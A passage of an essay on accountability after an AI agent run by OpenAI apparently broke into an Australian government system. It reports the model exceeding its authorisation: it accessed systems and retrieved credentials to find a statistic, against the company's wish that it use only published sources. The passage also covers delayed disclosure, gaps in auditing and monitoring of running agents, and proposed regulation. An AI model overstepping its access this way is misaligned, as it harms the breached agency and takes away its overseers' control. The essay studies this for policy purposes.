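The first phase, giving information, went badly. OpenAI sent its email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, the secrets that let people or programs into a system, but its later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government's inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the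 timing and method of disclosure inadequate.

The government was also responsible for some of the delay. Nine of the 92 days passed between OpenAI's email and the news reaching the prime minister's office. PM&C found that the government's procedures were designed for malicious attacks and were not suited to recognising something this unfamiliar.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew from the United States to appear before the Australian inquiry. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he called the company's response "not good enough". He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, and had since learned that it was better to give partial information early. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email.

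That last admission is the most worrying part of the story. An accountable party came forward only because OpenAI searched its old records, which it began doing after the separate breach of Hugging Face in July. Signed requests from the agent would have made little difference, since nobody at the agency was looking for an intruder. OpenAI's records were good enough to reconstruct what had happened, so the agent was auditable, but for weeks nobody audited it. Such audits are also expensive. By early October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents.

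### Whether anyone met the tracing condition

OpenAI itself says the model took unauthorised actions to find the statistic it had been told to find. It therefore failed to track at least one important reason, the company's wish that it use only published sources, but tracing is harder to judge.

Part (b) is easier. Anyone running a major AI company in June 2026 could have known that people would blame them if one of its agents broke into a government system. Part (a) requires that someone was also in a position to understand that this model might do so. OpenAI had given it access to the live internet without the full safeguards of its public products. PM&C says that incidents of this kind "were warnings months ago", which suggests that the danger was foreseeable in general. But it also says that even the companies developing the technology do not yet know the full extent of the risks.

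If "in a position to understand" means being able to find out, whoever approved the run probably met the condition, because they could first have tested the model without connecting it to outside systems. If it means having good grounds to expect this sort of behaviour from this particular model, there is too little evidence to say that anyone met it. In its statement, OpenAI described only what "we" intended and authorised, and Kwon answered for the company without saying that the run had been his decision. Australia got answers from an organisation, which largely satisfies accountability but does not establish that any one person understood the model and the responsibility it brought.

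The laws discussed above would have helped little even if the portal had been in Europe. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Product Liability Directive compensates people, not government agencies, and OpenAI had not put the model on the market. A rule like the British one for senior managers would have identified someone to question, but the British rule applies to financial firms.

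Australia now plans to fill some of these gaps. On 10 November the government announced a new AI safety regulator, compulsory reporting of security breaches and independent checks of the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Compulsory reporting would address the delay most directly, but a company can report only breaches it has noticed, so the requirement would work better alongside a duty to monitor agents while they run.

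Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. Hacking offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and possibly no human at OpenAI knew of or intended any hacking. Australia already has a "failure to prevent" offence for foreign bribery. A company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, even if its managers knew nothing, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Under a similar law for AI agents, a court could convict a company without finding any individual who understood the agent. Ignorance would also be a poor defence, because a company that had never tried to find out what its agent might do would struggle to show that its procedures were adequate.
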